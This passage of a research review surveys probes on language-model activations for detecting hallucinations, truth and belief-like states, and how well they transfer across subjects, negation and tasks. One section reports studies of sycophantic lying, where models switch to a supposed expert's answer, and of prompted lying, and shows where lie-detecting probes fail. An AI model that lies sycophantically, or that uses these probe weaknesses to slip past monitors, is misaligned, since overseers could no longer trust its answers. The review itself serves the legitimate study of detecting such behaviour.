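
They ran two tasks from computer security. In the open-recall task, the model reads a description of an attack technique or a software weakness and writes its catalogue number. An answer counts as an error if it contains a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. The other task is a multiple-choice test. These are the results with the fullest version of the baseline:

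| Model and task | Output side | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On open recall, the probes perform very well on their own but add almost nothing to the baseline. One reason is that the baseline is already close to perfect. The catalogue number Qwen wrote is enough alone to give an AUROC of 0.983. The same invented number can appear in both the training and the test answers, so a classifier can partly memorize which numbers are fake. When Li and colleagues found a better way to present the numbers to the model, the Qwen probe's AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its gain over the baseline rose only to 0.004.

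The other reason is that the probe and the detector may make the same errors. In the earlier AUROC example with six statements, the detector ordered 8 of 9 pairs correctly. If a probe also gets 8 of 9, combining the two could get all nine right if the probe misorders a different pair, but it can't help if both misorder the same one. The probe's AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, so AUROC alone can't show whether the probe is worth adding.

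The activations add about as much on open recall as on multiple choice if each gain is measured as a share of the distance left to a perfect score. Llama's gain of 0.004 on open recall is 14% of the distance from 0.971 to 1, and its gain of 0.039 on multiple choice is 17% of the distance left there. For Qwen, the shares are 14% and 16%. Even so, a gain of 0.004 would rarely matter to a user.

A weak baseline makes activations look more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the sampling statistics, the gain from activations went up, but the combined detector got worse. Including the explanations that Llama wrote with its multiple-choice answers cut the gain from 0.060 to 0.039.

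Even the multiple-choice gains don't prove that the probe detects something about the model itself. The baseline represents text mostly by counting words and strings of characters, so it captures the meaning of the question and answer far less well than a language model's activations do. The probe could beat the baseline for that reason alone, in which case activations from a different language model should work just as well.

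### A second model that only reads

Rathmayr and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth. They gave the source documents, the question and the finished answer to an "observer", a model that had not written the answer and generated no text itself. They then used a logistic regression on the observer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens at a middle layer, to estimate whether the answer contained unsupported claims. Across four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers.

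In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's comparison, the probes that scored near 0.5 on the same dataset had at most 400 training answers, whereas Rathmayr and colleagues used 15,090. The smaller training set is the most likely explanation for the difference in scores, although the choice of layers and settings may also have contributed.

Part of the observer's score comes from recognizing which model wrote the answer. GPT-4 made unsupported claims in 9% of its answers and Mistral 7B in 56%, so a probe scores higher if it treats anything in Mistral's style as suspect. The best observer's AUROC was 0.894 across all answers but averaged 0.857 within a single writer's answers. Answer length explains less of the score. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881.

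Probing the activations still worked much better than asking directly. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observer models whether any part of the answer lacked support, the probability of "Yes" gave AUROCs of only 0.42 to 0.73. They used one untuned prompt, so a better prompt might narrow the gap. The result shows that a probe can extract more information than a model's verdict provides, but these observers were reading answers they had not written.

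An observer works well here because the source and the answer are both on the page, so any competent reader can look for a mismatch. When the model answers from memory, an observer has less evidence, but a second model has often learned the same facts or can at least tell that a question is obscure. Kirin found that a language model trained to judge the visible text predicted success on the logic puzzles about as well as the probe did, both across puzzles and between two answers to the same puzzle. Much of what his probe detected was therefore also in the visible text.

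A direct test of self-diagnosis is to train one probe on the model that answers and another on a different model, then see which better predicts the first model's mistakes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does this, using the best probe from any other model for comparison. It also cites earlier work in which a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes made for one model, which suggests that models have little private information about their own correctness.

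The comparison is harder to interpret, however, when two models get mostly the same questions right. A probe on either model will then predict the other's mistakes well, even if each model also has some private information. The informative questions are those that only one model answers correctly. A probe that detects only general difficulty has to make the same forecast for both models on those questions, so it must be wrong about one of them.

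Using an observer model to read another model's text has practical advantages. One probe covered all six writers in RAGTruth, including two closed models whose activations outsiders can't read, and removing a writer from the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. But the probe is an external check on the writer, because it reads the observer's activations instead of the writer's own.

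### What the probe can learn by itself

A probe with thousands of weights can also score well on its training examples by memorizing them. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this when they trained probes on all the numbers in each activation. With the largest observer, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the activations to 512 numbers before training raised the AUROC on new answers to 0.894, and stronger regularization worked at least as well.

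Testing on new examples reveals this sort of memorization but can miss others. A probe trained on statements about cities might learn something about each city and then do well on new statements about the same cities. Li and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks, which test for this. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces their labels with arbitrary ones. For statements about cities, one could toss a coin for each city and give every statement about it the resulting label. If a probe predicts truth with 90% accuracy and the coin-toss labels with 85%, most of its success may come from its capacity to memorize. If the accuracies are 90% and 55%, the activations must make truth much easier to extract than an arbitrary label.

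Shuffling the labels also shows how large a margin can arise by chance. Kazei's probes had a slight advantage because he compared the best of 29 layers with the best of only four question-based classifiers. After repeating the comparison with shuffled labels, he concluded that a margin of about one percentage point should not count as evidence. Wang's probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen serves a similar purpose.

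### The case for hidden knowledge

These controls mostly weaken the case that probes read the model. The strongest argument for that case is that models have hidden knowledge, meaning that their activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than their outputs do. Researchers measure this by collecting many candidate answers to a question and calculating how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. The result is called external knowledge if the score is based on token probabilities and internal knowledge if it is based on activations. In three open-weight models that answered from memory, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by a relative 40% on average. In some cases the internal score ranked the candidates perfectly, yet the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

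No amount of repeated sampling would reveal an answer of that kind. The gap could arise because recognizing an answer is a different task from producing it, just as people can recognize a name they failed to recall. But the comparison somewhat favors the internal score, because it comes from a probe trained on labelled examples to use the activations, while token probabilities are usually used without any such training.

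*Revealing economic facts* (2025) supports the case with numbers instead of names. A linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answer, especially for less common statistics. This held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. The advantage also appeared when the linear model was trained only on labelled examples of other statistics, which makes it less likely that the labels supplied the knowledge. However, the activations might contain only related facts about a place, such as how urban or wealthy it is, and the linear model might be estimating the statistic from those.

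When a probe outperforms a method that uses only the model's outputs, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the output-based method is. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 multiple-choice questions to compute the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. For each new question, they then picked the answer whose activation lay furthest along that direction. On science questions, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 66.5% with this method and 44.4% when they picked the answer with the highest log-probability. For detecting wrong answers, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability. They concluded that models' activations contain more information about correctness than their outputs use.

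However, log-probability is a weak baseline because it depends heavily on how an answer is worded. Beating it doesn't show that activations contain more information than the best output-side signals. Armstrong and colleagues got their largest gains on TruthfulQA, 38 to 52 percentage points across five models. Clues in the wording may explain part of those gains, since text similarity alone reached an AUROC of 0.69 on that dataset.

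*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a cleaner test, designed to remove the clues in the text. A model reads a list of moves that an ant makes on a grid, followed by a proposed final position. Each false position is the correct one for some other path, so a classifier that sees only the position scores exactly 0.500. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, while the margin in the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54. The probe had a clear lead only where the model could do part of the calculation, as expected if the probe was detecting that calculation and not a feature of the text.

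## How far probes carry to new subjects, tasks and phrasings

A probe is useful only if it works on statements that nobody has labelled yet. Researchers therefore measure transfer, a probe's performance on subjects, tasks or phrasings that its training examples did not include. Probes usually transfer well from one set of short factual statements to another. They do much worse on problems with several steps, on unfamiliar tasks and on answers the model wrote itself. Researchers disagree about the reason. Models may have no general representation of truth, or they may have one that probes trained on one kind of example fail to find.

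### Negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on affirmative statements and found that they failed on negated versions, even though the negated statements required no new knowledge. Such a probe may have learned a property like "true and contains no negation", which can't be distinguished from truth in training data where no statement contains "not".

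Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave a more specific explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). In their account, truth shifts a statement's activation along two directions. Along the general direction θ_G, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated. The polarity-dependent direction θ_P also separates true from false affirmative statements, but it puts negated ones the wrong way round. The activation of a statement is then roughly

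x ≈ μ + t θ_G + t n θ_P

where μ is the average activation, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If every training statement is affirmative, n is always 1 and a probe can't tell the two directions apart, so it uses both.

The result depends on which direction is stronger. In this invented example, the first number in each activation is its component along the general direction, and the second is its component along the polarity-dependent direction. Training a difference-of-means probe on the two affirmative statements gives the direction (1, 2) in the early layer and (2, 1) in the middle layer.

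| Statement | In fact | Early layer | Score | Middle layer | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | true | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

Both probes classify every affirmative statement correctly. The middle probe also classifies every negated statement correctly, but the early probe misclassifies all of them. If the two directions were equally strong, every negated statement would score 0.

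Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every true statement below almost every false one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

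At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analyzed, each explained about 33%, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a passing stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. A probe's accuracy on affirmative statements doesn't reveal this shift, because it is about as high at layer 7 as at layer 20.

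In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute failures on negation to weak models instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted transfer to negated statements as successful if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six for the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Capability may well matter, but the choice of layer could explain some of the failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13, close to where the two directions are balanced, and a probe from a few layers later might have succeeded.

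Errors caused by negation are also fairly easy to fix. In the example, averaging over all four statements cancels the second number and leaves only the general direction. Bürger and colleagues designed a slightly more elaborate probe. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), it finds one direction that predicts truth and another that predicts whether a statement is negated, then classifies a statement by its position along both. When Bao and colleagues tried this probe on Llama 3.1 8B, its output closely resembled that of an ordinary difference of means.

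### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check while keeping the subject the same. All of these use the same knowledge of which cities are in which countries:

- "The city of Paris is in France."
- A statement that joins two such facts, for example that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany.
- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille."
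- "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

A probe trained on the simplest statements and read at layer 25 transferred well to the first three kinds but not to the five-city lists. Two-city lists probably cause no trouble because the model can check each city separately, without keeping a count. Training on two-city lists didn't help with five-city lists, where that probe had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. So the activations contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but mostly along a different direction.

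Arithmetic gave a similar result. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Yet it did almost as well on the simple statements about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

One possible reason is that the model hasn't finished the calculation by the full stop, where the probe reads its internal state, so there is no verdict for the probe to detect. With some prompts, even a probe trained on three-operation sums was barely better than guessing on new three-operation sums. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could solve these problems, and the harder statements were also longer, so they can't fully separate the effects of difficulty and length. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may manage more steps before the same problem appears.

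### Instructions, typos and translations

The text around a statement also affects how well a probe transfers. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the truth direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without it. Probes trained without the question did much worse at some layers when it was present, and on the counting tasks they did worse at every layer. Probes trained with different versions of the question had similar directions, so its exact wording mattered little. A developer who trains a probe on bare statements and uses it in a chatbot, where every answer follows a question, could run into the same problem.

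Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed the statements themselves. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the result was by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

Perplexity is another form of the mean log-probability described earlier. A mean of −0.05 gives a perplexity of 1.05, and a mean of −2 gives 7.4, so unusual text has a high perplexity.

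Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered text, so their experiment tests whether the information is still there for a probe to find rather than testing transfer directly. On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got steadily worse as the text's perplexity rose. The model's answers when asked whether the statements were true got worse even faster. The pattern held across four datasets and ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, although the rate of decline varied a lot. Of the models compared, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was the least robust and Gemma 3 4B was the most robust.

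The fall in AUROC depended little on whether the models could answer the questions. When Haller and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the AUROC started higher but fell at least as fast. It also fell less on some subjects than on others, for example less on sociology than on world history. Neither the model's accuracy on a subject nor how familiar the text was to the model explained these differences.

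Some of the decline may come from the alterations rather than the model. A typo in "Tantalum has the symbol Ta" can make a true statement false, and machine translation can introduce errors. Translation caused a larger decline than the perplexity of the translated text would predict, which fits this explanation but could equally mean that the models represent facts less clearly in French and Spanish. Still, these probes were trained on the altered text, and a probe trained on clean text would probably do no better on it, so the results probably overstate how well probes transfer.

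Negation was the exception, leaving the AUROC of the retrained neural-network probes almost unchanged. This supports the view that probes fail on negation because of what they have learned, not because the activations lack the information.

### From curated statements to a model's own answers

Probes lost some accuracy when Servedio and colleagues replaced Azaria and Mitchell's random falsehoods with plausible ones, such as a crocodile living in the savanna. This happened even though they also dropped facts that the model seemed not to know. The loss varied by topic. At the best layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell from 92% to 89% on cities but from 79% to 58% on animals, though the animal figures are rough because that test had just 116 statements. Training on plausible falsehoods recovered only about a third of the average loss, which suggests that plausible errors are harder to detect even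 for a probe trained on them.

Probes did even worse on a model's own answers. When asked about Guinevere's husband, Llama 2 sometimes named Arthur and sometimes Lancelot. Servedio and colleagues trained probes on such answers to questions from 13 quiz websites and tested them on answers to questions from a fourteenth. At the layer that worked best for Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 54% to 65% depending on the website. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help, and probes trained on the old template statements also did poorly. Results were similar with two other sets of questions.

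The probes did badly even when they were trained on data from the same task, so poor transfer can't be the whole explanation. If there is little for a probe to detect in the task it was trained on, it has learned little that could transfer to other tasks.

### From one task to another

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues had three models of up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and mathematics. They trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Probes carried over reasonably well between sets of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed between general knowledge and biology or mathematics. Orgad and colleagues had found a similar pattern with other datasets.

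To explain the failures, Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of the probes. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

Most pairs of tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues describe as nearly orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The similarity also predicted transfer only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.59.

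They then trained probes that used only a few of the numbers in each activation. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared fewer than 15% of their chosen numbers. This is only limited evidence that the probes detect different things, because when several numbers carry much the same information, this kind of training tends to pick one of them somewhat arbitrarily. Two probes can therefore use different numbers to detect the same thing.

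The transfer measurements are more convincing evidence than the geometry. A probe trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted combination of the six single-task probes also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, even though Azizian and colleagues chose the weights using labelled answers from that task. A probe with 16 small networks and a mechanism for choosing between them did no better than the linear one.

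### When the task gives the answer away

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) got even worse results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They trained five detectors on RAGTruth, where a model answers from supplied documents, and tested them on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55, so none was much better than guessing.

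Part of the reason is what the detectors had learned from RAGTruth. It combines three tasks: answering questions, summarizing, and turning structured data into prose. The last of these produces far more errors. Among the test answers, about 82% of the data-to-prose answers contained a hallucination, compared with about 34% of the others. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore built a deliberately naive detector that flags every data-to-prose answer and nothing else. Of the hallucinated answers, 54% came from that task, against 12% of the sound ones, so the naive detector's AUROC is

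0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71

The published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same data. One of them, ReDeEP, estimates how much a model relies on its stored knowledge instead of the documents. Its AUROC was 0.73 across all three tasks combined, but 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 within the individual tasks. A linear probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the activations, probably because those prompts contain data in a distinctive format. SQuAD lacks that format, so a detector that relies on it would lose that signal there.

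Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was also close to chance, with a few exceptions. But some of the detectors were weak even on the task they were trained on. Logistic regression had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.60 there, partly because Dubanowska and colleagues had chosen its layer for performance on the combined data. The study is strong evidence that a good score on a mixture of tasks can be misleading, but weaker evidence about whether a detector that works well on one task would transfer to another.

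### More favourable results

Probes seem to carry over better to new tasks when they are trained on many tasks. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), Liu, Chen and colleagues first trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 82% on new questions from that set but 54% on eight other datasets, below the 63% they got by asking the model directly. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on three other kinds. Accuracy rose to about 70% for Llama 2 7B and 77% for Mistral 7B.

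The variety of training tasks mattered much more than the number of examples. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. A probe trained on few tasks can rely on clues that happen to go with truth in those tasks, and more examples of the same tasks only reinforce that reliance. Adding different tasks makes such clues less reliable, so the probe has to use something the tasks share.

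However, the probes may be detecting something other than truth. Liu and colleagues gave the models answers to read, and for many datasets a GPT model had written the false ones. If its falsehoods have a recognizable style, a probe could learn that style from the training tasks and detect it in the test tasks. Azizian and colleagues avoided this problem by using the models' own answers, but they had only six tasks to train on. The two studies differ in the variety of the training data and the source of the answers, and either difference could explain why one study's results are so much more encouraging.

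Bao and colleagues tested whether a probe trained only on short factual statements could judge a model's own answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered each trivia question 20 times, and 55% of its answers were correct. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones, which is useful, but most errors still got through. The questions also ranged from easy to hard, so some of the benefit may come from detecting hard questions.

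The probes trained on statements also did better on multiple-choice exam questions than probes trained on such questions. Simple statements may make good training examples because the model has almost certainly learned the facts, so the labels match what it represents. Many hard exam questions test facts the model hasn't learned, and those examples add noise.

### A spectrum of truth directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the conflicting results on how well probes transfer by arguing that a model has many truth directions at once. Some work for almost every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on a single kind of statement finds a mixture of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on the mixture.

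They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, with five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
- Ethical: "I told the jury the correct information", which the model labels as wrong or not wrong.

Probes transferred well among all five. A probe trained on definitions, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

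Ying and colleagues then built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a message in which a supposed expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. For comparison, they kept the same question and biography but had the expert prefer the model's original answer. The model switched to the expert's answer about 8.5% of the time.

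Each prompt in the expectation-inverted lying dataset contained the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by one of Azaria and Mitchell's statements. Because the user expected falsehoods, a true statement counted as the lie. A probe that responded only to literal truth would therefore score 0 on this dataset, and one that responded only to the user's expectation would score 1.

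Probes trained on the five kinds of truth had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. Transfer in the other direction also failed. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which is unsurprising given the reversed labels. But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each.

Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect with a probe trained on other statements. Such probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models showed a similar change in the probes' directions only when Ying and colleagues regularized the probes much more strongly, so the effect of post-training is less certain than the probes' failure to transfer.

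### Measuring the angle between two probes

Ordinary cosine similarity between probes predicted little of this transfer. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with excellent transfer, because it counts every dimension equally. Each Llama 3.3 70B activation has 8,192 numbers, but nearly all the variation between statements lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions and still classify every statement the same way.

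Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of all the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Weighting each term by the variance of its number gives a cosine of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because the probes have the same coefficient for the number that varies a lot and differ only on the one that hardly varies.

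Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This suggests that the low similarities Azizian and colleagues reported exaggerate how different the tasks are. The failures they measured still stand, because those results don't depend on any cosine.

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, since its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. This makes the result less surprising, because if one probe classifies the test data almost perfectly, another probe whose scores closely match will also do well. The formula describes well why transfer succeeds or fails, but it can't predict performance in a domain without labelled examples, because one of the two probes has to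 be trained on that domain.

### What failed and successful tests can prove

A probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists. In the negation example, the first number alone separates true from false for all four statements in the early layer. The probe still gets the negated ones backwards, because the second number separated true from false even more strongly in the affirmative statements it was trained on. Those statements contained no evidence that the second number was unreliable.

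Ying and colleagues found evidence of both general and specific directions in the same model. They trained one probe on all their datasets together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of the statements in each dataset correctly. They then trained a separate probe on each dataset with the shared directions removed. Most still worked well on their own dataset but were close to chance on the others.

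A single direction can work in every domain it was trained on without representing anything the domains have in common. Suppose that truth changes only the first number of an activation in geography, only the second in arithmetic and only the third in law. A probe with weights (1, 1, 0) classifies geography and arithmetic perfectly, but gives every legal statement a score of zero. Its direction is just the sum of the separate directions for geography and arithmetic. Training on legal examples would change the weights to (1, 1, 1) and fix the problem for law, but not for other new domains.

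Something like this may happen in real models. Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven of their tasks, and it did only slightly worse than the separate probes. A probe made by adding up the separate probes' weights did about as well. Ying and colleagues also consider this explanation, partly because of an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. Adding most of the domain-specific directions to the model's activations slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while adding the general direction slightly reduced it.

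The evidence for a shared direction is stronger for the five kinds of truth than for the lying datasets, because probes trained on one kind of truth worked on the others without any examples from them. For the lying datasets, the evidence comes only from joint training. The joint direction can't represent literal truth alone, since the same true statement counts as honest in one dataset and as a lie in another.

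A fair test of a general probe must therefore exclude an entire domain from training. Liu and colleagues' 70% to 77% and the shortfall that Azizian and colleagues found on each held-out task both come from tests of this kind. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most varied data possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed". Anyone who wants to use a probe on a new subject still needs labelled examples from that subject, if only to check whether the probe works there.

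## Whether the probe detects truth or what the model believes

A probe that worked on every subject could still be detecting something other than truth. A model computes its activations from its parameters and its input text, so they can't contain a fact that the model never learned, and they may contain errors that it learned as facts. The probe might therefore be detecting a belief-like state, which is an internal state that represents a statement as true, whether or not it is, and plays some of the roles of a belief.

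Truth and belief-like states can combine in four ways. In this table, only the third column is invented:

| Claim | In fact | The model represents it as | Result from a perfect belief detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | true | true | No flag, correctly |
| Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau | true | false | False alarm |
| Lagos is the capital of Nigeria | false | true | Missed error |
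| Sydney is the capital of Australia | false | false | Caught error |

A perfect belief detector flags every claim that the model represents as false, and no others. It misses sincere errors, such as the claim that Lagos is Nigeria's capital, which was true until 1991 and still appears in older texts. It also flags true claims that the model represents as false.

Such a detector could score quite poorly on AUROC, the usual measure. Suppose that of 100 claims, 60 resemble the Canberra claim, 10 the Bissau claim, 20 the Lagos claim and 10 the Sydney claim. The detector flags 10 of the 30 false claims and 10 of the 70 true ones, so its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.33 − 0.14)/2 = 0.60. A low AUROC therefore doesn't show that a probe fails to read belief-like states. If the score is high, that may only mean the model was rarely mistaken about the test claims.

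The number of errors a belief detector can catch depends on how often the model writes claims it represents as false. A model may do this when it plays a character, when a user presses it to agree, when its developer has trained it to avoid a subject, or when random sampling picks an unlikely token. Errors about famous people that come from association are probably more like the claim about Lagos, which the model represents as true.

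### What the labels leave open

Researchers often train probes on claims such as "Paris is in France", because the label is indisputable and the model has almost certainly learned the fact. But this means that the model's belief matches the truth for nearly every training statement. A probe for truth and a probe for belief would have the same labels and training loss, so the data can't favour one over the other.

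A probe may also be tracking some other property that often accompanies truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) lists "true and easily verifiable online", "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community". To tell these apart from truth, a dataset would need claims that have one property but not the other. But test sets need settled answers, which rules out contested claims like "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

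The probes that failed on negation in Levinstein and Herrmann's tests had probably learned another such property. Their accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences were negated, even if the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Adding negations to a dataset is much easier than removing a property that nobody has thought of.

Labels cause a different problem when the model hasn't learned the fact. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The label is "false" because Bissau isn't in Congo, but a model that has never encountered Bissau may not represent the claim as either true or false. A probe's scores are also hard to interpret, since a score of 0.5 could mean the model has little information about the claim or the probe is bad at reading this kind of claim.

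One way to measure a person's beliefs is to pay them for accurate probability reports. Suppose someone reports a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. A person who is 70% sure expects 79 cents from reporting 0.7 and only 70 cents from reporting 1, so they earn more on average by reporting honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money, and it's unclear whether it would value money if it could. They therefore propose looking inside the model, since researchers can access its internal states much more easily than those of a human brain.

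### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for what counts as a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means that a probe's readings are mostly right on claims where the model should have true beliefs. Someone interpreting a stranger's language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and the same approach makes sense here. Probes do well by this standard on short factual statements. The standard doesn't require accuracy on hard questions, so a probe's failure on obscure facts doesn't count against it.

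We can test whether a probe's readings are coherent without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe that gives "even" 0.8 should give "odd" about 0.2. Its readings should also stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and remain coherent for combined statements such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Many probes fail these tests because a negation or a question placed before the statement can distort their readings.

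Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's internal states to work across subjects. The evidence is mixed, because probes transfer well between kinds of simple statement but poorly between tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein include this standard mainly for practical reasons. A model could represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense, but a probe trained on geography would then be no help with medicine.

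The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. One test is to change the state and see whether the output changes to match. If researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", a model that relies on this state should stop recommending an umbrella for a walk in the rain. Marks and Tegmark's experiments, in which adding a truth direction changed a model's verdicts, are evidence of use, but only for one narrow task. A general test is difficult because output depends on more than belief. An honest model and a deceptive one would benefit equally from accurate beliefs but write opposite things.

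### Finding a direction without labels

If labels can't separate truth from belief, one option is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for a direction that behaves coherently:

1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Record an activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
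3. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability p of being true, by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σᵢ { [p(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − p(xᵢ⁻))]² + min(p(xᵢ⁺), p(xᵢ⁻))² }

4. Average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term in L is small when the two probabilities add up to a number close to 1. A probe could minimize that term by outputting 0.5 for everything, so L has a second term that is small when one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 adds 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 to the sum, whereas a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 adds 0.25.

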